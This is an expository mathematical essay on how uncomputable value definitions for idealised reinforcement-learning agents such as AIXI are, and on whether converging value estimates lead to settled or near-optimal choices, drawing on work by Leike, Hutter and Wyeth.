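For a fixed m, a program can approximate the sum from below. If the sum also never fell as m grew, we could search through all horizons at the same time, and every amount we found would be a permanent lower bound. But it can fall. An environment that pays a reward at each of its first thousand steps and then ends contributes to the sum up to m = 1,000 and contributes nothing afterward. To say that the value is below q, we therefore have to say that from some horizon on the sums stay low:

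∃ℓ ∃m₀ ∀m ≥ m₀ ∀k: φ(m, k) < ψ(ℓ).

Here φ(m, k) is the k-th rising estimate of the sum for horizon m, and ψ(ℓ) is a rising estimate of the product of q, the probability of the history so far, and a discounting constant. That probability appears because the value is calculated from the present onward, which requires dividing by the probability of the history so far. The four quantifiers merge into two, "there exists" followed by "for all". So "the value is below q" is a Sigma-2 statement, and the value function is at Pi-2.

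Leike and Hutter describe the iterative value as conditioning on surviving forever, because it counts rewards only in timelines that never end. A simplified version of the hard environments they build from this feature shows why no computable guesses converge to the iterative value in general. Suppose that at each step t, an environment runs a program p on input t and gives a reward of 1 only once p halts. If p halts on every input, the rewards never stop and the value is 1. If p first fails to halt on input 1,000,000, the agent collects 999,999 rewards, the environment ends, and the iterative value is 0. Computable guesses can't even converge to within 0.4 of the value in general, because such guesses would distinguish the two cases.

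If an environment is certain to continue and the discount weights are computable, the value is computable too, because rewards after some horizon barely affect it. The extra quantifier arises because the environment might end and the definition counts no rewards from environments that do. A value function that counts the rewards received before the end is limit-computable.

### A prior restricted to programs that never stop

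Solomonoff's prior has a variant with the same problem. The prior gives each string of bits x the probability that a universal computer (one that can run any program) prints something beginning with x when we choose its input by tossing coins. We can approximate this probability from below in the same way as Omega, adding 2⁻ᵏ whenever a program of k bits prints x. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the continuations of x together have less probability than x, when the two should be equal.

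The variant, which Leike and Hutter call the measure mixture, counts only programs whose output goes on forever. This makes it a probability measure up to a constant factor. But to know whether a program counts, we now have to know whether for every length there is a step at which its output is longer than that. This has the same form as "good years keep coming forever", and the measure mixture is at Pi-2.

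Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that the measure mixture of one specially built universal computer is not limit-computable. In a slightly specialized version of their argument, the computer has one reserved program for each number n, which it runs when the input is n + 1 ones followed by a zero. The reserved program prints those same bits, then prints another zero each time it sees the n-th ordinary program halt on a further input. All the other programs come in pairs, and each program in a pair prints the other's output with every bit flipped.

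The paired programs give the same weight to the string of n + 1 ones followed by a zero and the string of n + 1 zeros followed by a one. Any difference between the two weights must come from the reserved program, which adds 2⁻ⁿ⁻² to the first string's weight if it prints forever and adds nothing if it doesn't. If guesses converged to both weights, we could eventually tell from the difference between the guesses whether the n-th program halts on every input. Leike and Hutter left open whether the measure mixture is this hard for every universal computer.

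One way to assign a value definition its level of uncomputability is to ask how hard it is to tell whether the value exceeds a threshold q. When the value is exactly q, this test can disagree with the test of whether computable guesses converge to the value. For example, let an option be worth 2⁻ᵏ if k is the first input on which a program p doesn't halt, and 0 if p halts on every input. Computable guesses converge to this value, but whether it exceeds 0 is a Sigma-2 question, and no computable method of guessing yes or no eventually settles on the right answer for every p.

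### Infinitely many failures

If a question isn't limit-computable, every program that produces guesses fails on infinitely many inputs, either by settling on the wrong answer or by never settling. If some program failed on only finitely many inputs, we could correct those with a table, as with deadlines in the previous section, and the question would be limit-computable.

We can construct the failures directly for "good years keep coming forever". We give w a copy of its own text, as in the earlier construction against stopping rules. Each year, w computes the system's current guess about w, then makes the year good if the guess is "no" and bad if it is "yes".

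- If the guesses settle on "yes", there are no more good years, and the right answer is "no".
- If they settle on "no", every year from then on is good, and the right answer is "yes".
- If they never settle, they don't converge to anything.

Adding idle instructions to w gives infinitely many other histories on which the same system fails.

Such a history needn't involve an adversary. For example, a town's years might be good exactly when somebody repairs the dikes, and people might repair them exactly when the official forecast is that the good years will run out. Whichever forecast the forecaster settles on will then be wrong.

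Suppose a system starts with a prior probability distribution over histories and updates it every year on what has happened. By a theorem of Paul Lévy, its probability that good years keep coming forever converges to 1 if they do and to 0 if they don't, except on a set of histories with prior probability zero. This seems to support the objection that a failure of this kind is infinitely unlikely.

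But suppose a program can compute these updated probabilities. Then another program can generate a history in which each year is good when the current probability is below 1/2, give or take a small rounding error, and bad when it is above. The probability doesn't converge to the truth on this history, so the prior must have given the history probability zero, even though a program generates it. Leike and Hutter prove that Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable in nearly the same way, using a sequence whose next bit always has probability at most 1/2 under the prior. A prior that gives every computable history positive probability would avoid this failure, but then no program could compute the updated probabilities. The objection is right that convergence has probability one, but for a system that has to run on a computer, this amounts to assuming that certain computable worlds are not the actual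 one.

### Settling on "yes" but not on "no"

To guess whether every year is good from some year on, we can guess "yes" after each good year and "no" after each bad one. If the answer is yes, bad years eventually stop and the guess stays at "yes" from then on. If the answer is no, bad years keep coming, so the guess keeps returning to "no" but may never settle there.

Kevin Kelly's *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996) calls a hypothesis verifiable in the limit if some method settles on "yes" exactly when the hypothesis is true. It is decidable in the limit if some method settles on the right answer either way. The questions decidable in the limit are the Delta-2 questions, and those verifiable in the limit are the Sigma-2 questions. The method for a Sigma-2 question uses half of Putnam's argument from the previous section, because there are candidate reasons for "yes" but none for "no".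 We guess "yes" while the current candidate keeps passing its checks. When it fails, we guess "no" once and move on to the next candidate. The guesses settle on "yes" if and only if some candidate never fails, but they may never settle if the answer is "no".

At Pi-2 the guarantee is reversed. To guess whether good years will keep coming forever, we guess "yes" right after each good year and "no" at all other times. This method settles on "no" if and only if the good years run out. If they don't, it guesses "yes" infinitely often but may never settle on it.

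The total number of mistakes is finite for a limit-computable question whatever the answer, but for a Sigma-2 question it is finite only if the answer is yes. Suppose the question is whether every year is good from some year on, and bad years come in years 10, 100, 1,000 and so on forever. The answer is no, but the method guesses "yes" nearly all the time. It is right only six times in the first million years, and its share of correct guesses shrinks toward zero after that.

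The form of the definition determines which answer comes with the guarantee, so the designer can't choose. For some definitions, neither answer does. One example is "good years keep coming forever in the north, and from some year on every year is good in the south". If every year is good in the south, checking this definition is as hard as any Pi-2 question, so no method settles on "yes" exactly when the answer is yes. If every year is good in the north, it is as hard as any Sigma-2 question, so no method settles on "no" exactly when the answer is no. A system can still keep separate guesses about the north and the south, each with its own partial guarantee.

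For the definition with a default, a system that follows the latest verdict gives the right answer from some episode on for every person whose reflection settles. For everyone else, the system keeps changing its guess and never stays on the default, which is the right answer for them. This guarantee may be quite good if most people's reflection settles, but no general test can identify the people it covers.

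### Guesses that keep returning to the right number

Something similar is possible when the value is a number. Suppose w gives each year n a welfare score wₙ between 0 and 1, and the definition values a history by the level below which welfare doesn't fall in the long run. Mathematicians call this number the limit inferior of the scores:

lim inf wₙ = supₙ inf (m ≥ n) wₘ.

To find the limit inferior, we take the greatest lower bound (the infimum) of all scores from each starting year n onward, and then the least upper bound (the supremum) of the results. It exists even if the scores swing up and down forever. The limit superior takes the supremum first and then the infimum, and gives the level above which welfare doesn't rise in the long run.

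Xizhong Zheng and Klaus Weihrauch built a hierarchy of real numbers from these operations, which *Growth-type invariants for Z^d subshifts of finite type* (2009) uses to study patterns on grids. A Sigma-1 number is the supremum of a computable sequence of fractions, like the limit of Specker's rising sequence. A Sigma-2 number is a supremum of infima, and a Pi-2 number is an infimum of suprema. Equivalently, the Sigma-2 numbers are the limits inferior of computable sequences of fractions, and the Pi-2 numbers are the limits superior. The numbers in both classes are exactly the limits of such sequences.

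So some individual numbers are not the limit of any program's guesses, although, as with Omega, some program prints the first two decimals of each. Such numbers also arise in problems that weren't designed to produce them. For example, a finite set of local rules for coloring a d-dimensional grid has an entropy dimension, which measures how fast the number of permitted patterns grows. The grid paper shows that every Pi-3 number between 0 and d, one level further up, is the entropy dimension of some such set of rules.

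If the true value is the limit inferior of a sequence of guesses, then for any tolerance ε, no guess is more than ε too low from some stage on, and infinitely many guesses are within ε of the true value. However, infinitely many others may be far too high. For Pi-2 values, such as the iterative value and the measure mixture, the true value is the limit superior of some computable sequence of guesses. From some stage on, none of these guesses is more than ε too high, and infinitely many are within ε of the true value, but infinitely many others may be far too low.

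### The same record either way

Suppose a system has observed a thousand episodes of reflection. The verdict has changed twelve times, most recently at episode 700, and is now "yes". It might stay at "yes" forever, change to "no" at a later episode and stay there, or keep changing forever. For each of these possibilities, a program could produce the same first thousand verdicts and then continue that way.

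The third continuation is impossible if value is defined as the plain limit and somebody has proved that the limit exists, but it may still be possible if the definition includes a default. The record is the same in both cases, and the system can do little better than rely on the latest verdict and whatever else it knows about the emulations. It can't discover the level of its target by watching the guesses, because any finite record is consistent with every level. Somebody has to work out the level from the definition and from how the process operates.

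A long stable stretch is no better evidence here than it was for convergent guesses. If the bad years are 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the history looks very much like convergence to an observer in year 900,000, and even more so to one in year 9,000,000.

For a system that has to make one decision at episode 1,000, a limit-computable definition without a computable rate offers no more assurance than a definition at Sigma-2 or Pi-2, because in both cases the current guess may be wrong and nothing in the record bounds the error. The boundary that Leike and Hutter draw at limit-computability matters more to a system that keeps acting and revising its guess. If the target is a limit-computable yes-or-no question, the system's guess will eventually become correct and stay correct, though the system won't know when this has happened. If the target is higher in the arithmetical hierarchy, the guess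 may still be wrong most of the time, however long the system runs.

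## Does a converging estimate of value lead to a settled choice?

A system needs estimates of value mainly to choose between options. Suppose its definition of value is limit-computable, so that its guess about each option converges to the true value, and suppose it always picks the option with the highest current guess. Its choice will usually settle as the guesses converge, but it may never settle if two options are exactly equally good. Finding out whether they are is harder than estimating the value of either one.

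### An agent that maximizes expected reward

Most of the exact results on this question concern AIXI, the idealized agent from the previous sections. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It doesn't know its environment, so it considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and it gives simpler environments more weight. It predicts with the weighted average of these environments, called the universal mixture, and shifts weight toward those whose predictions were more accurate. AIXI then takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward under this mixture, discounting later rewards so that the total stays finite.

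AIXI is optimal only relative to its prior. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, but AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment. A strange prior can make it behave badly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the "dogmatic prior", under which the agent is nearly certain that it will never receive any reward again if it departs from some fixed policy. If that policy yields a tolerable reward, the agent follows it forever, even where another policy would yield more.

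### Why choosing is harder than evaluating

The difficulty appears even when a program can calculate every value to any precision. Let option C be worth 1/2, and let the value of option D depend on a program p that takes no input:

- If p never halts, D is worth 1/2.
- If p halts at step k and prints 1, D is worth 1/2 + 2⁻ᵏ.
- If p halts at step k and prints anything else, D is worth 1/2 − 2⁻ᵏ.

To find the value of D to within 2⁻ⁿ, we run p for n steps. If p is still running, 1/2 is close enough. So D's value is computable. But no program can pick a best option for every p. If one could, we could write a p that runs this chooser on p's own text, prints 1 if the chooser picks C, and prints 0 if it picks D. Either way, the chooser has picked the worse option. The chooser may pick either option when C and D are tied, but that doesn't help because they aren't tied for this p.

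The same problem occurs one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy when values are limit-computable. Let g(a, s) be the guess at stage s about the value f(a) of option a. Then a is strictly better than b exactly when there are a margin q > 0 and a stage t such that g(a, s) − g(b, s) > q for all s > t. This is a Sigma-2 condition. Its negation, "a is no better than b", is Pi-2, and so is "a and b are equally good". As with the Sigma-2 questions of the previous section, a system can settle on "a is better" if that is true, but if a and b are tied, it may never settle on that answer.

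Leike and Hutter turn this into a general upper bound. They break ties between the best actions by choosing the one that comes first in a fixed order. The chosen action must then be strictly better than every earlier action and at least as good as every later one. If the values are at level Delta-n, the first condition is Sigma-n and the second is Pi-n, and their combination is at Delta-(n+1). So a value function at Delta-n gives an optimal policy (a rule that assigns an action to every possible history) at Delta-(n+1).

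They also show that a policy can need the extra level. In a simplified version of their construction, one action is certain to be worth 1. The other is worth the sum of 2⁻ⁱ⁻¹ over all inputs i = 0, 1, 2, … on which a program p halts. Running p for longer on more inputs gives estimates that rise toward this sum, which equals 1 exactly when p halts on every input. An agent that prefers the second action in a tie therefore takes it exactly when p halts on every input, and whether p does so is not a Delta-2 question.

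That example depends on the order of the list. An agent that broke ties in favor of the sure action could take it every time and never go wrong. But changing the order doesn't help in general. Suppose we give all the programs in the argument about C and D a halting oracle. Then D's value becomes limit-computable, and no chooser with a halting oracle always picks a best option. Hence no limit-computable chooser does either.

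### Letting ties fall where they may

For some environments, an agent can avoid the extra level by randomizing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses reflective oracles, which Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein developed. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does this randomized program output 1 with probability above r?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. If the probability is exactly r, the oracle may answer either way, or at random.

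To choose between actions α and β with values V(α) and V(β), the agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

1/2 + (V(α) − V(β))/2

and asks whether this probability is above 1/2. It takes α if the oracle answers yes and β if it answers no. If one action is better, the oracle has to give the right answer. If they are tied, any answer will do, so nobody has to detect the tie. This policy is exactly optimal in any environment that a randomized program with the same oracle can simulate, and Leike proves that some reflective oracle is limit-computable.

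*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends these methods to players who have to learn each other's strategies, and sometimes the game as well. The resulting policies are limit-computable too. In a tie, the probability of taking each action converges, but the action itself may still be chosen at random, so a system with a settled policy could act differently each time it chooses.

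### Settling for nearly the best

Most people wouldn't mind losing a billionth of the achievable value. In the example with C and D, an agent that accepts such a loss can run p for thirty steps and then choose. If p is still running by then, the two options differ in value by less than a billionth.

The general argument uses a bound on regret, which is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the chosen one. Let e be the largest error in the current guesses, b the best option, and c the option with the highest guess. Writing v for true values and g for guesses,

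v(b) − v(c) = [v(b) − g(b)] + [g(b) − g(c)] + [g(c) − v(c)] ≤ e + 0 + e.

The middle term is at most zero because c has the highest guess. Regret is therefore at most twice the largest error. It reaches that limit only if the guesses underestimate the best option by e and overestimate the chosen one by e. Overestimating the chosen option is common and is known as the optimizer's curse.

If a system can find every value to within ε/2, it can choose with a regret of at most ε. Leike and Hutter use this to show that a value function at Delta-n gives an ε-optimal policy, one that always stays within ε of the best achievable value, that is also at Delta-n. Their printed proof bounds the loss from a single choice, assuming all later choices are optimal, but a policy makes many choices and its losses add up. The proof is easily fixed by limiting the loss to less than ε/2 on the first choice, ε/4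 on the second, ε/8 on the third and so on, which keeps the total below ε.

The table gives the levels they obtain for an agent with an infinite future and discounted rewards. The two versions of AIXI differ in whether they count rewards from histories that end.

| Agent | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Delta-2 | computable |
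| AIXI, counting all rewards | Delta-3, never computable | Delta-2, for some universal machines not computable |
| AIXI, counting only histories that never end | Delta-4, for some universal machines not limit-computable | Delta-3, for some universal machines not limit-computable |

In every row, tolerance lowers the upper bound by one level. For the second version of AIXI, that isn't enough to reach limit-computability, because its value function is not limit-computable.

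Leike and Hutter write in the abstract of their later journal article that AIXI is not limit-computable but has limit-computable ε-optimal approximations. The first claim is slightly stronger than the results in the table support. For the version of AIXI that counts all rewards, the proven lower bound rules out only a computable optimal policy, so these results leave open whether a limit-computable one exists.

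### Switching forever

Suppose option A is worth 1/2 and the system knows it. Its guess about option B at stage t, from t = 2 on, is

1/2 + (−1)ᵗ/t.

A converging estimate does not always lead to a settled choice. If option A is worth 1/2, and the estimate of option B's value converges to 1/2 but is above it at even stages and below it at odd ones, a system that picks the option with the higher estimate will switch between B and A forever. Its regret is always zero, because the options are equally good.

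If B were worth 0.51 instead and the guesses approached that number in the same way, the system would still pick A at every odd stage up to 99, each time with a regret of 0.01. From stage 100 on it would always pick B. In general, once the errors stay below half the gap between the best option and the next best, the best option always has the highest guess. With finitely many options, the system can therefore keep switching forever only between options tied for best. Regret converges to zero in any case, because it is at most twice the largest error.

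This is reassuring if the system can carry out each choice instantly, but less so if A is a bridge and B is a tunnel. A builder who keeps switching between two equally good projects finishes neither. The regret of each choice doesn't include this loss, because it is calculated by comparing the values of the finished bridge and the finished tunnel.

The system will settle permanently on one option if it keeps its current option until some rival's guess is ahead by more than ε/2, and then switches to the option with the highest guess. From some stage on, all the guesses are within ε/8 of their true values. The difference between any two guesses is then within ε/4 of the true difference, so it can change by at most ε/2 between any two later stages. Right after a switch, no rival is ahead, so none can later get ahead by more than ε/2. The system therefore switches at most once after that stage.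 Once it has settled, no rival's guess is ahead by more than ε/2, so no rival is truly better by more than ε/2 + ε/4 = 3ε/4, and the system's regret is below ε.

With ε = 0.1, the system in the example switches for the last time at stage 19, when A is ahead by 1/19, or about 0.053. At stage 20, B is ahead by exactly 0.05, which isn't enough to cause a switch, and the system stays with A forever. We can identify the last switch because we know the formula for the guesses, but a system without a convergence rate can't determine whether its latest switch was the last.

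If the required lead shrinks to zero as the guesses improve, the switching may never end, although any final choice would be exactly optimal. For any schedule of shrinking leads, there are two equally good options whose guesses take turns being ahead by twice the required lead. The schedule would have to shrink more slowly than the errors, and choosing such a schedule requires a convergence rate. Leike and Hutter let the tolerance shrink at any computable rate, but only from one of the agent's time steps to the next. Each time step is a new decision with its own sequence of guesses, and the tolerance stays fixed within that decision.

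All this assumes that a best option exists. One does when there are finitely many options, and discounting ensures that AIXI has a best policy too, but in other cases there may be none. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a utility function under which an agent should eventually take a particular action, but always does better by waiting one more step. For instance, the action might be worth 1 − 1/t if taken at step t, and nothing if never taken. An agent that waits whenever waiting is better never acts, so it gets nothing. Tolerance helps here too, because an agent willing to lose up to ε can act once t is larger than 1/ε, when further waiting could gain less than ε.

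### What tolerance does not fix

Tolerance removes the need to detect ties, but even when two options differ greatly in value, which one is better can depend on whether a program halts. Option B from the first section is worth 1 if a program runs forever and 0 if it halts, while the other option is worth 1/2. Choosing with a regret below 1/2 therefore requires correctly determining whether the program halts.

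Leike and Hutter build a universal mixture in which AIXI faces such choices. Half the weight is on a special environment that behaves like an ordinary universal mixture until the observations form a signal of n − 1 ones followed by a zero. After the signal, action α gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. Action β gives a reward of 1 at every step if the n-th program halts, and otherwise the environment ends without giving any reward. An eighth of the weight is on the ordinary mixture, under which either action could be better. The signal doesn't change these weights, since both parts assign it the same probability.

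If the n-th program halts, β is better by at least

(1/2)(1 − 1/2) − 1/8 = 1/8,

and if it doesn't, α is better by at least (1/2)(1/2) − 1/8, which is also 1/8. Because 1/8 is more than 1/9, any policy that is ε-optimal for ε = 1/9 takes β exactly when the program halts. No computable policy can do that for every n. Making the tolerance smaller only makes the requirement stricter.

This result is for a specially built universal machine. Leike and Hutter prove for every universal machine that no computable policy is exactly optimal for AIXI. Suppose some computable policy π were optimal. Then there would be a computable environment μ that gives reward 0 as long as the agent follows π, and reward 1 forever once it does anything else. Because μ is computable, AIXI's prior gives it some positive weight w. An agent that follows π in μ receives no reward, and since AIXI learns to predict the rewards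 of its own policy, its expected future reward falls toward zero. But μ predicts everything that happens, so its weight never drops below w, and deviating from π has an expected reward of at least w. The expected reward from following π eventually falls below w, which contradicts the assumption that π is optimal.

The second proof doesn't carry over to ε-optimal policies in general. It shows that a computable policy eventually forgoes an expected reward of about w, which contradicts ε-optimality only if w is larger than ε. If the policy is complicated, μ is too, and its weight may be tiny.

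### Vanishing regret and acts that cannot be undone

If a system faces the same decision every day and its guesses converge, its regret will exceed ε on only finitely many days. That may be good enough if a mistake loses one day's value. But an irreversible act happens at one particular stage, so the decision requires knowing the regret at that stage.

The bound of twice the largest error is useful there only if the size of the error is known. For example, when the program is still running at stage 1,000, the guess about option B is 1, and its error is either 0 or 1. The only safe figure for the error is 1, so the bound on regret is 2. But regret can't exceed 1 anyway, because all the values lie between 0 and 1. The actual regret from picking B is either 0 or 1/2.

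Regret can vanish even when the outcome is disastrous. Leike discusses asymptotically optimal agents, which in every environment of some class eventually do about as well as anyone could from their current position. Some environments contain traps, situations that no later action can improve. An agent in a trap satisfies the definition, because all its actions are now equally bad and therefore all optimal. An agent that is to be asymptotically optimal everywhere even has to walk into every possible trap, since any of them might turn out to contain something valuable. Leike credits Toby Ord with the summary that the agent either ends up in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal. Leike's agents are uncertain about their environment, while a system with unfinished value calculations may know its environment perfectly well. But irreversible acts pose the same problem for both, since regret is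 measured only against the options still available and may be zero because the good ones are gone.

### Whole-number scores

Ties stop being a problem if the scores are whole numbers. Suppose a system has to choose the candidate with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity from a finite set. Its estimate for each candidate can fall only finitely many times, so after some stage all the estimates are exact. From then on, tied candidates have equal estimates, and a system that breaks ties alphabetically always makes the same choice.

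With whole-number scores, the exactly best candidate is limit-computable, so the system needs no tolerance. The extra level of uncomputability disappears because testing whether two whole-number limits are equal is also limit-computable. The system compares its current guesses, and its answer is correct and stops changing once both guesses have settled on their limits. In the example of endless switching, by contrast, the guesses approach 1/2 but never reach it. But whole-number scores don't help the system detect when it has finished.

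The choice also settles with infinitely many candidates if the system is minimizing complexity. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ objects have a complexity of at most n bits, because each needs its own program. Once the system's guess for some candidate is n bits, only finitely many others can match or beat it. The guesses for those eventually become exact, and the guesses for the rest never fall to n.

June Ku's procedure for working out a brain's beliefs and desires makes a selection of this kind when it looks for the decision algorithm that best explains the brain. Whether the selection settles has to be inferred, because it depends on how her code combines several criteria. One criterion in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* is "a high rate of compression" of the brain's causal transition function. This rate is probably a ratio of two whole numbers, which becomes exact once both numbers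 do, so using a ratio would not stop the selection from settling.

The other criteria include probabilistic coherence and instrumental rationality, and their scores could be any real numbers. If Ku is right that Kolmogorov complexity is the only uncomputable part, a program can calculate these scores to any precision. The system can then treat two candidates as tied until its calculations are precise enough to show a difference. Once the complexity estimates are exact, any real difference eventually shows and tied candidates stay tied, so every comparison settles. This works even with infinitely many candidate algorithms, provided that greater coherence can make up for only a limited number of extra bits. On these assumptions, the system eventually settles on one explanation of the brain, though no program can calculate in general when this will happen. If some other criterion were only limit-computable,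 such as an average over infinitely many inputs with no known rate of convergence, the system could again switch endlessly.

Even then, ties may matter more in this procedure than in a choice between actions. If two actions have equal value, it makes no difference which one the system takes. But two explanations of a person's brain might have equal scores and attribute different desires to her, and alphabetical order would then determine which desires the procedure attributes to her. The stubborn rule does not solve this problem, because it only guarantees an explanation whose score is within ε of the best, and such an explanation could still attribute very different desires to her than the best one does.

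## Can a value definition be rewritten so that it can be approximated, and what does that change?

If a definition of value is too high in the arithmetical hierarchy to be approximated, its designer can change it. Sometimes a small change is enough to make computable guesses converge. But the new definition describes a different function, which may rank the same options differently. Somebody then has to judge whether the new ranking corrects the old one or reflects a different goal.

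### Counting the rewards of a history that ends

AIXI's iterative value isn't limit-computable because it ignores all rewards from histories that end. Leike and Hutter replace it with the recursive value, which counts them:

W = (1/Γ) Σₘ Σₕ γₘ rₘ P(h).

The first sum runs over all future steps m, and the second over all histories h up to step m. P(h) is the probability of h given what has happened so far, rₘ is the reward at step m, γₘ is its discount weight, and Γ is the total weight of all future steps. A reward at step 3 therefore counts in proportion to the probability of receiving it, even if the history ends soon afterward.

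Rewards are never negative, so adding a step never lowers the sum, and a program can approximate the sum from below. To get P(h), we divide by the probability of the history so far, which we can also approximate only from below. Estimates of the quotient can rise or fall, but they converge.

The recursive and iterative values agree if the environment is certain to continue forever, but they can rank actions in opposite orders if it may end. In an example by Leike and Hutter, action α gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends. Action β gives a small reward, such as 0.01, and the environment continues forever without any further reward. The recursive value of α is a hundred times that of β. The iterative value of α is 0 because its only history ends, so an agent that maximizes iterative value takes β. It would still take β if that small reward were reduced further, as long as it stayed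 positive.

For AIXI, replacing the iterative value with the recursive value is a correction, because the agent was supposed to maximize expected reward and only the recursive value makes it do so. Leike and Hutter explain that the iterative formula naturally adapts the search used in two-player games and causes trouble only because an environment may end. But they made the change for computability, and they decline to debate whether an environment can end. A designer who really thought a history was worthless unless it lasted forever would get the wrong agent from the recursive value, even though it is easier to approximate.

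### Death or ignorance

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, extends AIXI from rewards to other utility functions over histories. This raises the question of how to interpret hypotheses whose probabilities don't add up. Suppose a hypothesis gives some history a probability of 1 but gives all its continuations together only 0.8. So far we have read the missing 0.2 as the chance that the environment ends, which Wyeth and Hutter call the death interpretation. They know of no strong argument for it. AIXI has to consider such hypotheses because no algorithm can pick out the programs whose probabilities do add up, so the missing 0.2 may only mean that the hypothesis doesn't fully specify what happens next.

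If we read the gap as ignorance, the hypothesis represents a whole set of probability distributions, called a credal set. It contains every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the hypothesis does. Wyeth and Hutter value a plan at its lowest expected utility over this set. For a utility function u that is never negative, the Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, gives this worst case:

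∮ u dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db.

Here ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the hypothesis gives to a utility of at least b. Suppose there are only two possible histories, worth 1 and 0.2. The hypothesis gives them probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and leaves 0.2 unassigned. The utility is certain to be at least 0.2, and the probability that it reaches any higher level up to 1 is 0.5. The integral is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Assigning the missing probability to the worse history gives the same result. If the missing probability were instead the probability of death, and death were worth 0, the value would be 0.56.

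For discounted rewards, the two readings often give the same value. If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation gives zero reward from then on, the same as death. The Choquet integral then equals the recursive value.

If 0 isn't a possible reward, the choice of interpretation can matter a lot. In one environment that Wyeth and Hutter describe, an agent can ask for a reward of 1 or 2 at each step. If it asks for 1, it always gets it, but if it asks for 2, it gets it with probability 1/2, and otherwise the environment produces nothing more. The reward at step t has a discount weight of 2⁻ᵗ. Under the death interpretation, always asking for 1 is worth 1 and always asking for 2 is worth 2/3.

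Under the ignorance reading, the agent doesn't know what follows when the environment stops producing output, but the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst case is a reward of 1 at every step. The value V of always asking for 2 then satisfies

V = ½(1 + V/2) + ½ · 1,

which gives V = 4/3. Wyeth and Hutter note only that this value is higher than under the death interpretation. The calculation shows that the ranking of the two plans is reversed as well.

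### Estimates that can only rise

The worst-case (Choquet) value has a computational advantage. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the best achievable Choquet value is lower semicomputable, meaning a program can approximate it from below, if the environment's probabilities are lower semicomputable and the utility function is lower semicomputable, nonnegative and continuous.

As a program runs, it finds more of the probability that the environment assigns to particular continuations. It counts the probability it hasn't yet found toward the worst continuation. Once it finds a portion, that portion counts toward a particular continuation instead, which can't be worse, so the estimate of the plan's value never falls. The program can do this for all plans in parallel and keep the highest estimate, which is always a lower bound on the best achievable value.

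This holds for values calculated from the beginning of the history. For values calculated from a later point, we must again divide by the probability of the history so far, and the estimates may fall. But that probability is the same for every action the agent can take next, so the agent can compare actions without dividing.

Under the death interpretation, the estimates are no longer lower bounds if rewards can be negative. Suppose death is worth 0 and every further step of life brings a reward of −1. At first the program has found little of the probability of staying alive, so its estimate is near 0. As it finds more, the estimate falls. If all rewards are negative, the estimates are upper bounds, and if rewards have both signs, the estimates are generally not bounds. The estimates still converge if the discount weights are computable, because for each plan we can approximate the sums of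 positive and negative rewards separately, and rewards beyond a distant horizon add little.

We could try to restore the lower bound by adding a constant to every reward so that none is negative. Leike and Hutter point out that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged if the environment never ends. If it can end, adding a constant can change the goal. An agent that receives −1 at each step of life prefers to die, and Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work that found this suicidal behavior. If we add 2 to every reward, each step of life is worth 1 and the agent prefers to live. Under the ignorance reading, the constant doesn't change the goal, because every history goes on forever and gains the same total.

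Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. An optimist could use the highest expected utility over the credal set instead of the lowest. For a computable utility function, the estimates could then only fall, because the program would keep moving probability from the best continuation to specific ones. Pessimism gives a bound that is more useful to a cautious agent, but that is only a practical reason to choose it.

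### What continuity rules out

A utility function is continuous if histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. More precisely, for any infinite history, the highest and lowest utilities among histories that share its first n steps both approach its utility as n grows. Discounted sums of bounded rewards are continuous.

A utility function is continuous if histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. The previous section's example, in which acting is always better one step later, is not continuous. A history in which the agent acts at step 1,000,000 is identical for 999,999 steps to the history in which it never acts, but the first is worth almost 1 and the second is worth 0. No plan is best because the agent can always do better by waiting one more step, but gets 0 if it waits forever. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best plan exists for every continuous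 utility function in their setting.

"Good years keep coming forever" isn't continuous either, since the first n years don't affect the answer, however large n is. We could replace it with a discounted count of good years, whose value is computable whenever a program produces the history. Suppose each year counts for 1% less than the year before. A history with a hundred good years followed by bad years forever then gets about 63% of the highest possible value, and a history with a hundred bad years followed by good years forever gets about 37%. The history in which good years run out scores higher, so the new definition no longer captures the concern that the original was meant to express. Lowering the discount rate only increases the number of early good years needed for this to happen, because at any fixed rate enough of them outweigh everything that follows.

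### Agents that reason about one another

Some definitions are hard to evaluate because they are circular. Suppose we define value as whatever two people would agree on if each took full account of the other's reasoning. If the first simulates the second, who simulates the first, neither simulation ever finishes. The reflective oracles of the previous section avoid this regress. Each person asks the oracle how likely the other is to do something instead of simulating the other's reasoning, and the other may be asking the oracle the same thing.

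*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a machine that queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Either answer would be wrong if the oracle always gave it. But if the oracle answers "yes" at random half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the definition allows any answer. For programs that may run forever, the definition also lets the oracle divide the missing probability between the two outputs in any way, provided all its answers are consistent with each other.

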